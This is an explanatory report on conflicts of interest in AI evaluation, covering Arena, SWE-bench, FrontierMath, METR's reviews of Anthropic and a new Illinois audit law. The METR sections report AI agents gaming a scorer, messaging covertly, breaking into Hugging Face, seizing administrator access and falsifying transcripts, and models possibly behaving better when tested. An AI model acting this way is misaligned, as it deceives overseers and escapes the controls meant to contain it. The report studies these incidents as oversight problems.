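SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, has 500 tasks from real problem reports in 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), a model gets the report and the code from before programmers fixed the problem, and writes its own fix. Software then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while the other checks that everything else still works. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, and the score is the share of tasks solved.

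Many requests have no single right answer, so the company Arena asks people to vote on AI models' answers. Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and used the names Chatbot Arena and LMArena until early 2026. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names.

A simple win rate would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the company uses the Bradley–Terry system, which resembles chess ratings. It assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings. If model A has rating *a* and model B has rating *b*, then on the usual chess scale the chance that A wins a vote is

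1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)).

A simulation by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, provides a worked pair. Model A has a true rating of 1450 and model B 1390, so A should win about 58.5% of votes. In the simulation it won 266 out of 437, or 60.9%. Arena sees only the votes, so it has to run the formula backwards:

*a* − *b* = 400 × log₁₀(266/171) ≈ 77.

The estimated gap is 77 points and the true gap is 60. With 437 votes, chance can easily move the estimate by 33 points in either direction, so an error of 17 is not unusual. Ten times as many votes would cut that margin to about 11 points.

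With hundreds of models, the software calculates the ratings that make all the recorded votes most probable. It can rank two models that were never compared directly if both were compared with the same other models. These indirect rankings become unreliable if Arena retires many models while users' requests change. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task, and retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the whole ranking. Arena now shows the best and worst rank each model could have, given the margins of error.

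### Meta's 27 private models

Singh and colleagues combined data on about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To learn which developers were testing unreleased models under code names, they also collected random match-ups from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. The models' answers can be wrong, so the counts are approximate.

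Before Llama 4's release, Meta had 27 private models on Arena's main leaderboard and another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and academic labs had none. A developer could see how each private version scored and release only the best, which inflates the published score in the same way as rating shopping.

The researchers simulated this effect. In their main text, they report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, but in a summary box they report about 100 points from only 10. These figures can't both be right under the same assumptions. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the first implies a standard deviation of about 27 points between versions and the second about 65.

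They also ran a small experiment on Arena. Two identical copies of one model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The margins of error were roughly 20 to 30 points, so the 17-point gap between the identical copies was within the range expected from chance. But a developer that can choose which score to publish still benefits from chance differences, because it can publish the higher score.

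Private testing also gives developers data. A company that runs its own model for Arena sees every request that users send to that model, while one whose model is hosted by someone else may have to ask for a sample of 20%. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data, Google 19.2%, and 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, a combined 29.7%. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in 34% of match-ups. The highest figure for Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%.

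The researchers tested how much such data helps by training three copies of a small model on mixtures with different amounts of it. They ran the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 requests from Arena's users, and had an AI model judge the answers.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
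| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge slightly declined. This is tuning to the test, which is possible without seeing the exact questions in advance. Seeing them would help, though, and 7.3% of the December 2024 requests in the researchers' data reappeared word for word in January.

Most of the researchers who wrote the paper worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared less often than its competitors. Their employment gives them an interest in the result, but it also let them run experiments that most outsiders couldn't.

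### What Arena disputed and what it changed

Arena replied that the simulated gain depended on a spread that the researchers had picked arbitrarily. The paper's contradictory figures support this objection. Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes came in.

New votes remove luck, but not a real difference in how much voters like each version. Arena sees this as a benefit, because it helps developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the voters' favourite is also the best model for other people and the developer releases it. Neither condition clearly held for Llama 4. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the downloadable version as a separate entry.

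Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said any developer could test as many private versions as its systems could handle, under rules it had published in March 2024. By its count, Cohere had tested nine models before release since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. But Arena promised to revise the rules to say explicitly that everyone could test several versions, so the existing rules had probably not made this clear.

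The dispute over open models was mostly about definitions. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models' share of the leaderboard and gave 40.9% instead. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models (8.9% of the data) separately from open-weight ones (29.7%). Together they make up 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena also correctly pointed out that ArenaHard, which uses fixed questions and an AI judge, is not the live leaderboard, but Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the two.

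Arena has since adopted some of the paper's recommendations, as its rules of April 2026 show (Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*).

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Not adopted: Arena sends private results to the developer, which can also withdraw a model during the test |
| Limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time | Not adopted: the only limit is what Arena's systems can handle |
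| List all retired models | Adopted |
| Give models a fair share of match-ups | Partly adopted: usually an equal chance, but more for new and leading models |

If Arena tested a model privately before its release, it now marks the public score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. In its 2025 reply, Arena planned to do this only for developers that tested more than ten models in parallel. A developer that wants a score before a model's public release must also confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. These rules deal fairly well with lucky scores and switched models, but they still allow a developer to try 27 versions and disclose only one.

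### Arena's customers

In September 2025 LMArena, as the company was then called, began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives customers a detailed analysis of how users rate their models, samples of the feedback and agreed delivery dates. The service's annualized revenue reached $30 million by that December and $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Customers pay for what they use, so revenue could fall quickly if a few large customers left. *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* (Roof and Drew) named OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as customers.

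Investors have put far more money into Arena than customers have. The company raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026)), bringing its total funding to about $450 million. Investors who value a company at 31 times its annual revenue expect a lot of growth, and AI developers are the obvious source of it.

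When Arena launched the service, it promised to evaluate every public model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". There is no evidence that it has moved a customer up the ranking. That would be risky, because Arena publishes its ranking software and some of its votes, which outsiders can use to recalculate ratings. They can't do this for private tests, because Arena leaves those votes out of its public data.

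The paid service could affect the ranking without any cheating. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said it competes "for the same dollar" as companies that supply human feedback for training AI models. A customer can therefore pay to learn what Arena's voters like, train its model to match, and rise in the ranking even if every vote is honest. NewsGuard's sale of lists of false claims to chatbot makers raises the same problem. Arena also has a commercial reason to keep customers' results private, because developers would probably pay less for a test if everyone could read their bad results.

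Competition is unlikely to fix this. Yupp, another start-up that ranked models by users' votes, closed in March 2026. Design Arena, a smaller ranking firm, has a similar business. Its revenue comes mainly from selling private evaluations and preference data to AI developers, according to Sacra, which researches private companies.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A benchmark's creators can also depend on a developer for funding. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had commissioned the work. It disclosed OpenAI's involvement that December, around the announcement of OpenAI's o3 model, and explained the terms only in January 2025, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI owned 300 problems that form the core of the benchmark and had access to most of the solutions.

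Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know that an AI company was paying. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, but acknowledged that the contract hadn't stopped it from telling contributors that the sponsor was an AI company. It said its communication with them should have been "more systematic and transparent".

Ownership gave OpenAI opportunities that its competitors lacked. A developer with the problems and solutions could train a model on them or, without training on them, use them to compare several versions of a model and release the one that did best. Epoch AI had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the material. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately but said that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on problems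 whose solutions OpenAI hadn't seen. Epoch AI had cited this held-out set as a safeguard, but Bruce, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that it wasn't finished yet.

The held-out set was to contain 50 problems. OpenAI would own these too and see the questions, but not the solutions. A set this small can expose heavy use of the solutions to the other 250 problems, but probably not light use. Suppose a model solves 34% of the 250 and 24% of the held-out problems. That 10-point gap could mean that the developer had used the solutions, or it could be chance. Chance would become an implausible explanation only at a gap of about 13 points.

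Epoch AI also changed its disclosure policy. It must now tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and it promised to publish both without being asked. It applied the policy to the harder problems that OpenAI later commissioned. Epoch AI can test any company's model on the original 300 problems and publish the results, but it still needs OpenAI's written permission to share those problems and solutions with anyone else. OpenAI therefore keeps its advantage, although competitors can now learn about it.

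### Errors that nobody is paid to find

Faulty tasks can make a benchmark favour some models even if its makers are neutral. Checking the tasks takes experts a long time, and the benefit goes to everyone who reads the scores. A developer with a high score has little reason to pay for this check, and a customer comparing two models is unlikely to read through 500 coding tasks first.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to repair an older benchmark. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the older benchmark, and OpenAI kept the 500 that seemed sound. Developers then quoted SWE-bench Verified scores in their announcements for about a year and a half. In February 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, covering 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

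In one task, the tests checked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that didn't appear in the instructions. A working fix would fail if the model had chosen another name. In other tasks, the tests checked for changes that the instructions didn't require.

About 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty. If no model could solve any of them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, so the benchmark could barely distinguish between better models.

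Some models solved such tasks anyway, apparently because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning referred to release notes that described the missing detail. OpenAI used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce parts of the original fixes or task descriptions. The tasks come from public code that developers commonly use for training, so a model can see the answers without its developer intending to cheat. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in the previous six months.

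OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a later audit of that benchmark. An automated review supervised by researchers found 200 broken tasks, and engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. By then the best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed some broken ones. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, which lets an incomplete fix pass.

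OpenAI deserves credit for publishing audits that reflected poorly on its own model and advice. But the first audit covered only tasks that an OpenAI model often failed. Selecting tasks this way tends to find errors that lower OpenAI's score and miss those that award undeserved points. A developer also chooses when to publish such an audit, and may be less eager to discredit a test on which it leads. Someone without a model in the ranking would have to fund a more balanced search.

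Epoch AI labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed" and runs only the 484 tasks it has been able to validate on its own systems.

### Can outsiders catch a biased ranking?

Readers can compare results across tests instead of trusting any single leaderboard. When a model does much better on Arena than on tests of mathematics or general knowledge, tuning to Arena's voters is one likely explanation. In the training experiment by Singh and colleagues, for example, extra Arena data raised ArenaHard results and left MMLU results almost unchanged. The comparison is weaker when a developer has tuned its model to all the popular tests, or when public answers to several of them have leaked into the training data.

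Evaluation firms also publish results that AI companies are unlikely to welcome. In October 2026 Arena released an Alignment Index, which ranks models partly by how often they take actions nobody requested, attribute facts to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI's models took several of the top places in the preliminary version, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth. This can't have pleased Anthropic, which presents itself as unusually careful about safety. But the ranking is only modest evidence of Arena's independence, because OpenAI, which did well, is a known customer.

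Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work and published the poor results, even though one of the models came from OpenAI, which had paid Epoch AI for hundreds of mathematics problems.

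## How do outside evaluators come to depend on AI companies?

Epoch AI could publish poor results for OpenAI's model because anyone can test a model that is on sale. But an evaluator needs a developer's help to study the developer's unreleased models or safety work. That need can lead to capture, as can ownership, revenue, personal ties and a developer's control over what the evaluator publishes. METR is the most revealing case because it takes no fees from AI companies and publishes many of its terms with them.

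### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

Promptfoo makes software that automatically attacks a customer's AI application. The software poses as an ordinary user or an attacker, records which attacks work and uses them to refine the next ones. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, Promptfoo's website listed teams at Anthropic and Google among its users. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo and would build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running AI agents in businesses.

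In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised users that the software would remain open source and would "continue to support a diverse range of providers and models". OpenAI also promised to keep building the open-source project, but its announcement contains no promise about other developers' models. The promise to support other providers matters more for neutrality, because a tool can stay open source while its staff spend most of their time on one company's products.

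Under the deal, OpenAI sells AI agents and owns a tool that customers use to find faults in those agents and in competing ones. It could look harder for weaknesses in competitors' models, or delay adding an attack that works on its own models. The tool's open code limits this danger because users can read the tests and other programmers can continue the project independently, but they can't do the same with the parts that OpenAI builds into Frontier. The purchase gives OpenAI an incentive to favour its own models, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has done so.

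A developer can also own part of an evaluator. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers and also publishes benchmarks and rankings of their models. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work. The deal gives Scale a reason to avoid embarrassing Meta, its largest outside shareholder, and gives Meta's competitors a reason not to share confidential models with Scale.

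However, part-ownership didn't stop competitors from using Scale's public tests. OpenAI recommended Scale's SWE-Bench Pro for a time, then dropped it because its tasks were faulty, not because of who owned Scale. Outsiders could examine those tasks, so ownership is less of a problem for a public benchmark than for a private audit.

### Fees, grants and free computing

Some evaluators couldn't operate for long without developers' money. Irregular earns most of its revenue from the largest AI developers, and OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. Developers can also fund an evaluator before it has anything to sell. In 2024 Anthropic offered to pay outside organisations to create benchmarks for its future models, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI*. This funding can pay for useful tests that nobody else would fund, but an organisation that hopes for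 another grant has a reason to choose tests the developer will like.

METR's funding comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which it calls "significant". It used roughly $400,000 worth during a six-day investigation at OpenAI.

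Free computing is a weaker incentive than a fee, because METR can't pay salaries with it. But METR uses it for general research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a developer that withdrew it would disrupt more than one audit. Outsiders also depend on METR to disclose such arrangements. In February, METR (2026) described its confidentiality policy, which covers funding and relationships with developers and sorts information into six levels, from public to highly restricted.

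### What an unpaid evaluator can lose

METR has long acknowledged that it needs developers' consent to audit. *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* lists companies' willingness to grant access as one factor in how much auditing it would do. An evaluator that depends on companies for access may hold back criticism even if it cares only about public safety.

Suppose that the evaluator expects to carry out *n* more reviews of a company, each worth *V* to the public. Publishing one harsh passage raises the chance of losing all of them by *d*. On average, the passage then costs the public

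*d* × *n* × *V*.

If including a passage makes an evaluator 5 percentage points more likely to lose ten future reviews, the evaluator can expect to lose half a review by including it. The evaluator would leave out any passage worth less than that to readers. Better access increases *V*, the value of future reviews, and so gives the evaluator more reason to keep quiet.

In a footnote to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR's report on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, the investigators explain that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies. They worried that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

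The disclosure counts in METR's favour, since a captured evaluator would probably have left it out. But readers can't tell which passages it applies to. To protect their future access, the investigators may have changed only a few adjectives, or they may have removed a criticism that OpenAI's customers would have wanted to read.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared evaluators who work inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisor for writing an unfavorable report.

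Gyges is right about METR's legal position, but dismissing METR would have consequences for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. If it expelled METR the week after a damning report, journalists and competitors would notice. Letting an agreement expire and hiring someone else would attract less attention, and Anthropic already has other evaluators.

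### Friends and shareholders

Evaluators and developers recruit from the same small field. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges quotes this disclosure and argues that if METR were held to the independence rules for accountants, it would probably have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic. Those rules would generally treat an auditor who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company as having a conflict of interest.

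Social ties can influence a review without anyone intending it. It is harder to call a safety argument careless after having lunch with the person who wrote it. The same ties can help an evaluator learn which questions to ask, and an employee may speak more frankly to someone they know. An evaluator with no connections to the field might be more independent but easier to mislead.

Shareholdings create a similar problem. Brundage and colleagues point out that many people with the right expertise own shares in AI companies, so excluding them would shrink the pool of auditors. Developers commonly pay staff partly in shares, so former employees, who know best how a developer trains and tests its models, are especially likely to own some.

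Anthropic thinks evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Such a rule shrinks the pool of evaluators, and extending it to competitors' shares shrinks the pool further. Suppose 100 people have the necessary skills, of whom 30 own Anthropic shares and another 30 own OpenAI shares. Excluding only shareholders in the audited company leaves 70 people for each audit, while excluding shareholders in either company leaves 40. The narrower rule makes audits easier to staff, but it lets someone who owns OpenAI shares evaluate Anthropic, and that person could gain from a harsh verdict.

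Organisations can have divided interests too. Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators. According to The Next Web, Accenture is also one of four consulting firms that OpenAI enlisted to bring Frontier to large companies, which gives it a commercial tie to a direct competitor of Anthropic. Any bias could favour either company, because a consulting firm may also want more work from Anthropic.

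### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The terms of these reviews have varied, as they did for METR's investigation at OpenAI.

| Published | Subject | What METR had | Company's control over METR's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, answers to questions, one structured staff interview | Review before publication; no changes |
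| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, answers to over two dozen questions | Veto and redaction; one point reworded |
| 26 August 2026 | OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts | Redaction; some details removed |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment in Anthropic's models | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto and redaction; neither used |
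| 5 November 2026 | Automated research at Anthropic | Private risk report and extensive other data | Redaction; most of the key evidence removed |

An outside evaluator's questions can lead a company to revise its own risk report. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One was that training hadn't rewarded the model for making its written reasoning look harmless, because such training would make a monitor that reads the reasoning less reliable. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

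METR wanted to check Anthropic's other answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but by publication it had interviewed only one. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power that went into the newer models. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's word for important facts, including some that it used to judge whether the conclusions about Opus 4 also held for Opus 4.1.

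In March 2026, METR had two major objections to Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6. The model might have recognised it was being tested and behaved better as a result, and Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. The main evidence for such a limit was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

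METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* points out that five of the 16 had originally answered differently, with three calling it likely and two already possible. All five changed their minds after a follow-up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them and recommended a more rigorous test than a survey. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible".

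METR was more critical of another Anthropic report, from February, which argued that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It accepted it because its own evaluations suggested that the model couldn't automate a key field, as did the lack of public reports of the model doing so.

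Anthropic had the right to veto the March review. It didn't use that right, but an unused veto can still affect a text, because the reviewer knows that a sufficiently unwelcome draft may never be published. Anthropic had the same right over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a short review published in October. The reviewers had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced better terms, and they based it solely on Anthropic's own report.

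Under a new arrangement, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its staff. They can publish their conclusions without a company veto (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

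The results of the closer access appeared in November, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement is more serious than a complaint about a survey, because an early warning is supposed to come before the risk is high.

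Readers can check little of the reasoning behind these conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

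The redactions were probably reasonable from Anthropic's point of view, and METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion. Six weeks earlier, a METR researcher had warned about this kind of arrangement in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argued that because the field has no settled methods for measuring whether a model might escape human control, it can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on "opaque judgment".

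### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, to find out what the models had done and why. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it defined which dates they could investigate and could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work.

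METR found that roughly 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a store of software packages. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR examined.

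OpenAI appears to have been helpful. On the first visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, some of which they already had. This suggests that OpenAI was not trying to hide the scale of the incident.

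The investigators still had to rely on OpenAI's word for a good deal. OpenAI assured them that nobody had redacted the transcripts, and they noticed no sign of redaction. They also accepted OpenAI's estimate that the main message board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through the package store. The estimate was consistent with what they saw, but they hadn't checked it carefully.

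The investigators also relied on OpenAI's technology to study OpenAI's models. The transcripts were too long to read, so they used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and its analysis sometimes adopted the attackers' point of view. In one case, the analysis failed to make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive in submitting code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description. The investigators noticed no lies, but weren't confident they would have detected them.

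OpenAI's redactions removed some context about how its internal model had been trained and used. The investigators' private report contained over 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. In the 2025 review of Anthropic, by contrast, METR changed neither its conclusions nor its tone in response to the company's review.

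The limits on scope probably mattered more than these edits. The investigators covered events only up to 13 July, and the agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure after that. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* points out that no outsider has independently investigated the events of 19 July, when agents obtained administrator access and took over active testing systems. The public account of that day comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI drew on METR's and Redwood's work for its analysis, but METR neither saw the report before publication nor verified it.

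METR has broader terms for its investigation of the break-ins by Claude models during Irregular's tests. Anthropic agreed to an initial period of eight weeks, which the two sides can extend, and agreed to give METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic employees may share confidential information with the investigators. In October 2026, METR also reported weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents.

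### Capture or honest agreement?

METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion about catastrophic risk in at least four reviews. This could be a sign of capture, but an honest evaluator would also have accepted the conclusion if the risk was low.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that an evaluator is captured. If the risk is low, a captured evaluator endorses the company's conclusion 99% of the time and an honest one 90% of the time. Four endorsements in a row raise the reader's estimate only to about 27%, even if each is independent evidence. Suppose instead that the evaluator publishes a conclusion the company would dislike, which an honest evaluator would do 30% of the time and a captured one 5%. That single report lowers the original 20% to about 4%.

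The percentages are invented, but they show why readers should give the most weight to disagreements that could harm the company. METR's view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold is one example. Its many smaller criticisms are weaker evidence of independence, because a captured evaluator could fill a review with minor objections and still endorse the conclusion. The review of the February report falls in between, because METR rejected Anthropic's argument but reached the same conclusion, partly from its own tests.

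Early drafts are also informative. METR removed two significant and six minor objections from its March review after Anthropic revised the risk report. This could mean Anthropic had fixed the problems or that METR had given in. Readers can investigate because METR published its reviews of both versions and listed the objections it had removed. METR recommends reading the review of the original version.

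The Gujarat experiment suggests a stronger test: comparing the same auditor's verdicts under different incentives. Someone could check whether METR judges similar evidence more gently when it comes from a developer that gives METR special access. A second evaluator that has no relationship with the company, and expects none, could also review the unredacted evidence. If the second evaluator repeatedly found a higher risk than the first, capture would become a more likely explanation, though the two might simply disagree about hard questions.

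OpenAI invited the investigators back after they had complained about missing data, and Anthropic gave METR more access after several critical reviews. This suggests that evaluators are fairly unlikely to lose access over one harsh passage. But METR hadn't rejected either company's central safety claim, and a developer might react differently to a report that its model was too dangerous to use.

An evaluator can also reach a reassuring verdict because neither it nor the company knows about a problem. In March, METR judged the risk from Opus 4.6 to be very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. It also suspected that the model had other misaligned behaviours that nobody had detected. Neither METR nor Anthropic yet knew about the January break-in by an early version of the model. Anthropic discovered it in August.

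## What do audit laws for frontier AI require?

METR can review AI developers' safety work only because the developers agree to it. From 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest developers to commission an independent audit every year. The auditor will check whether a developer has followed the law and its own published safety plan, which is different from checking whether its models are safe. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the state has no explicit right to read the full report.

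### The audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The audit requirement applies only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

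From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. The framework must cover ten topics, including the danger thresholds the developer uses and how it protects unreleased models from theft.

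The audit then works as follows:

1. The developer hires an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later.
2. It gives the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of documents it has published under the Act. It may forbid notes and copies, and require the auditor to read everything on its premises.
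3. The auditor writes a signed report on whether the developer has "substantially complied". The report explains any material deviations, assesses internal controls, and describes the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.
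5. The developer keeps the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years.

The Act doesn't mention testing models or interviewing staff. An auditor could ask to do both, but a developer might refuse and argue that it had already handed over the necessary materials. The Act also sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The duty to have a framework starts on the same day as the duty to hire an auditor, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

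The audit covers compliance only with Section 10 of the Act, which contains the rules on frameworks, model documentation and misleading statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in Section 15, so a developer that failed to report an incident could pass its audit, unless it had promised in its framework to report such incidents. Some law firms describe the audit as broader than it is. Cooley (2026), for example, calls it an audit of compliance with the whole Act.

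Most of the break-ins during cyber tests in 2026 probably wouldn't have counted as critical safety incidents. The Act's definition requires death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The OpenAI agents that falsified parts of their transcripts might meet the last condition, but lawyers could dispute that.

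Only the attorney general can enforce these rules. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The first penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and a smaller share for bigger companies, so bad publicity may matter more than the fine.

### How independent is the auditor?

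The Act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* interprets this as allowing payment for the audit but no other financial interest. But the Act doesn't define "financial interest". A strict reading would disqualify a red-team vendor that already earns most of its revenue from the developer, while a lenient one might bar only shareholdings and loans. It is also unclear whether the free computing that METR accepts would count.

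The rule covers the two organisations but not their employees. If someone on the audit team owns shares in the developer, the report must disclose the conflict, but the Act doesn't clearly require that person to step aside.

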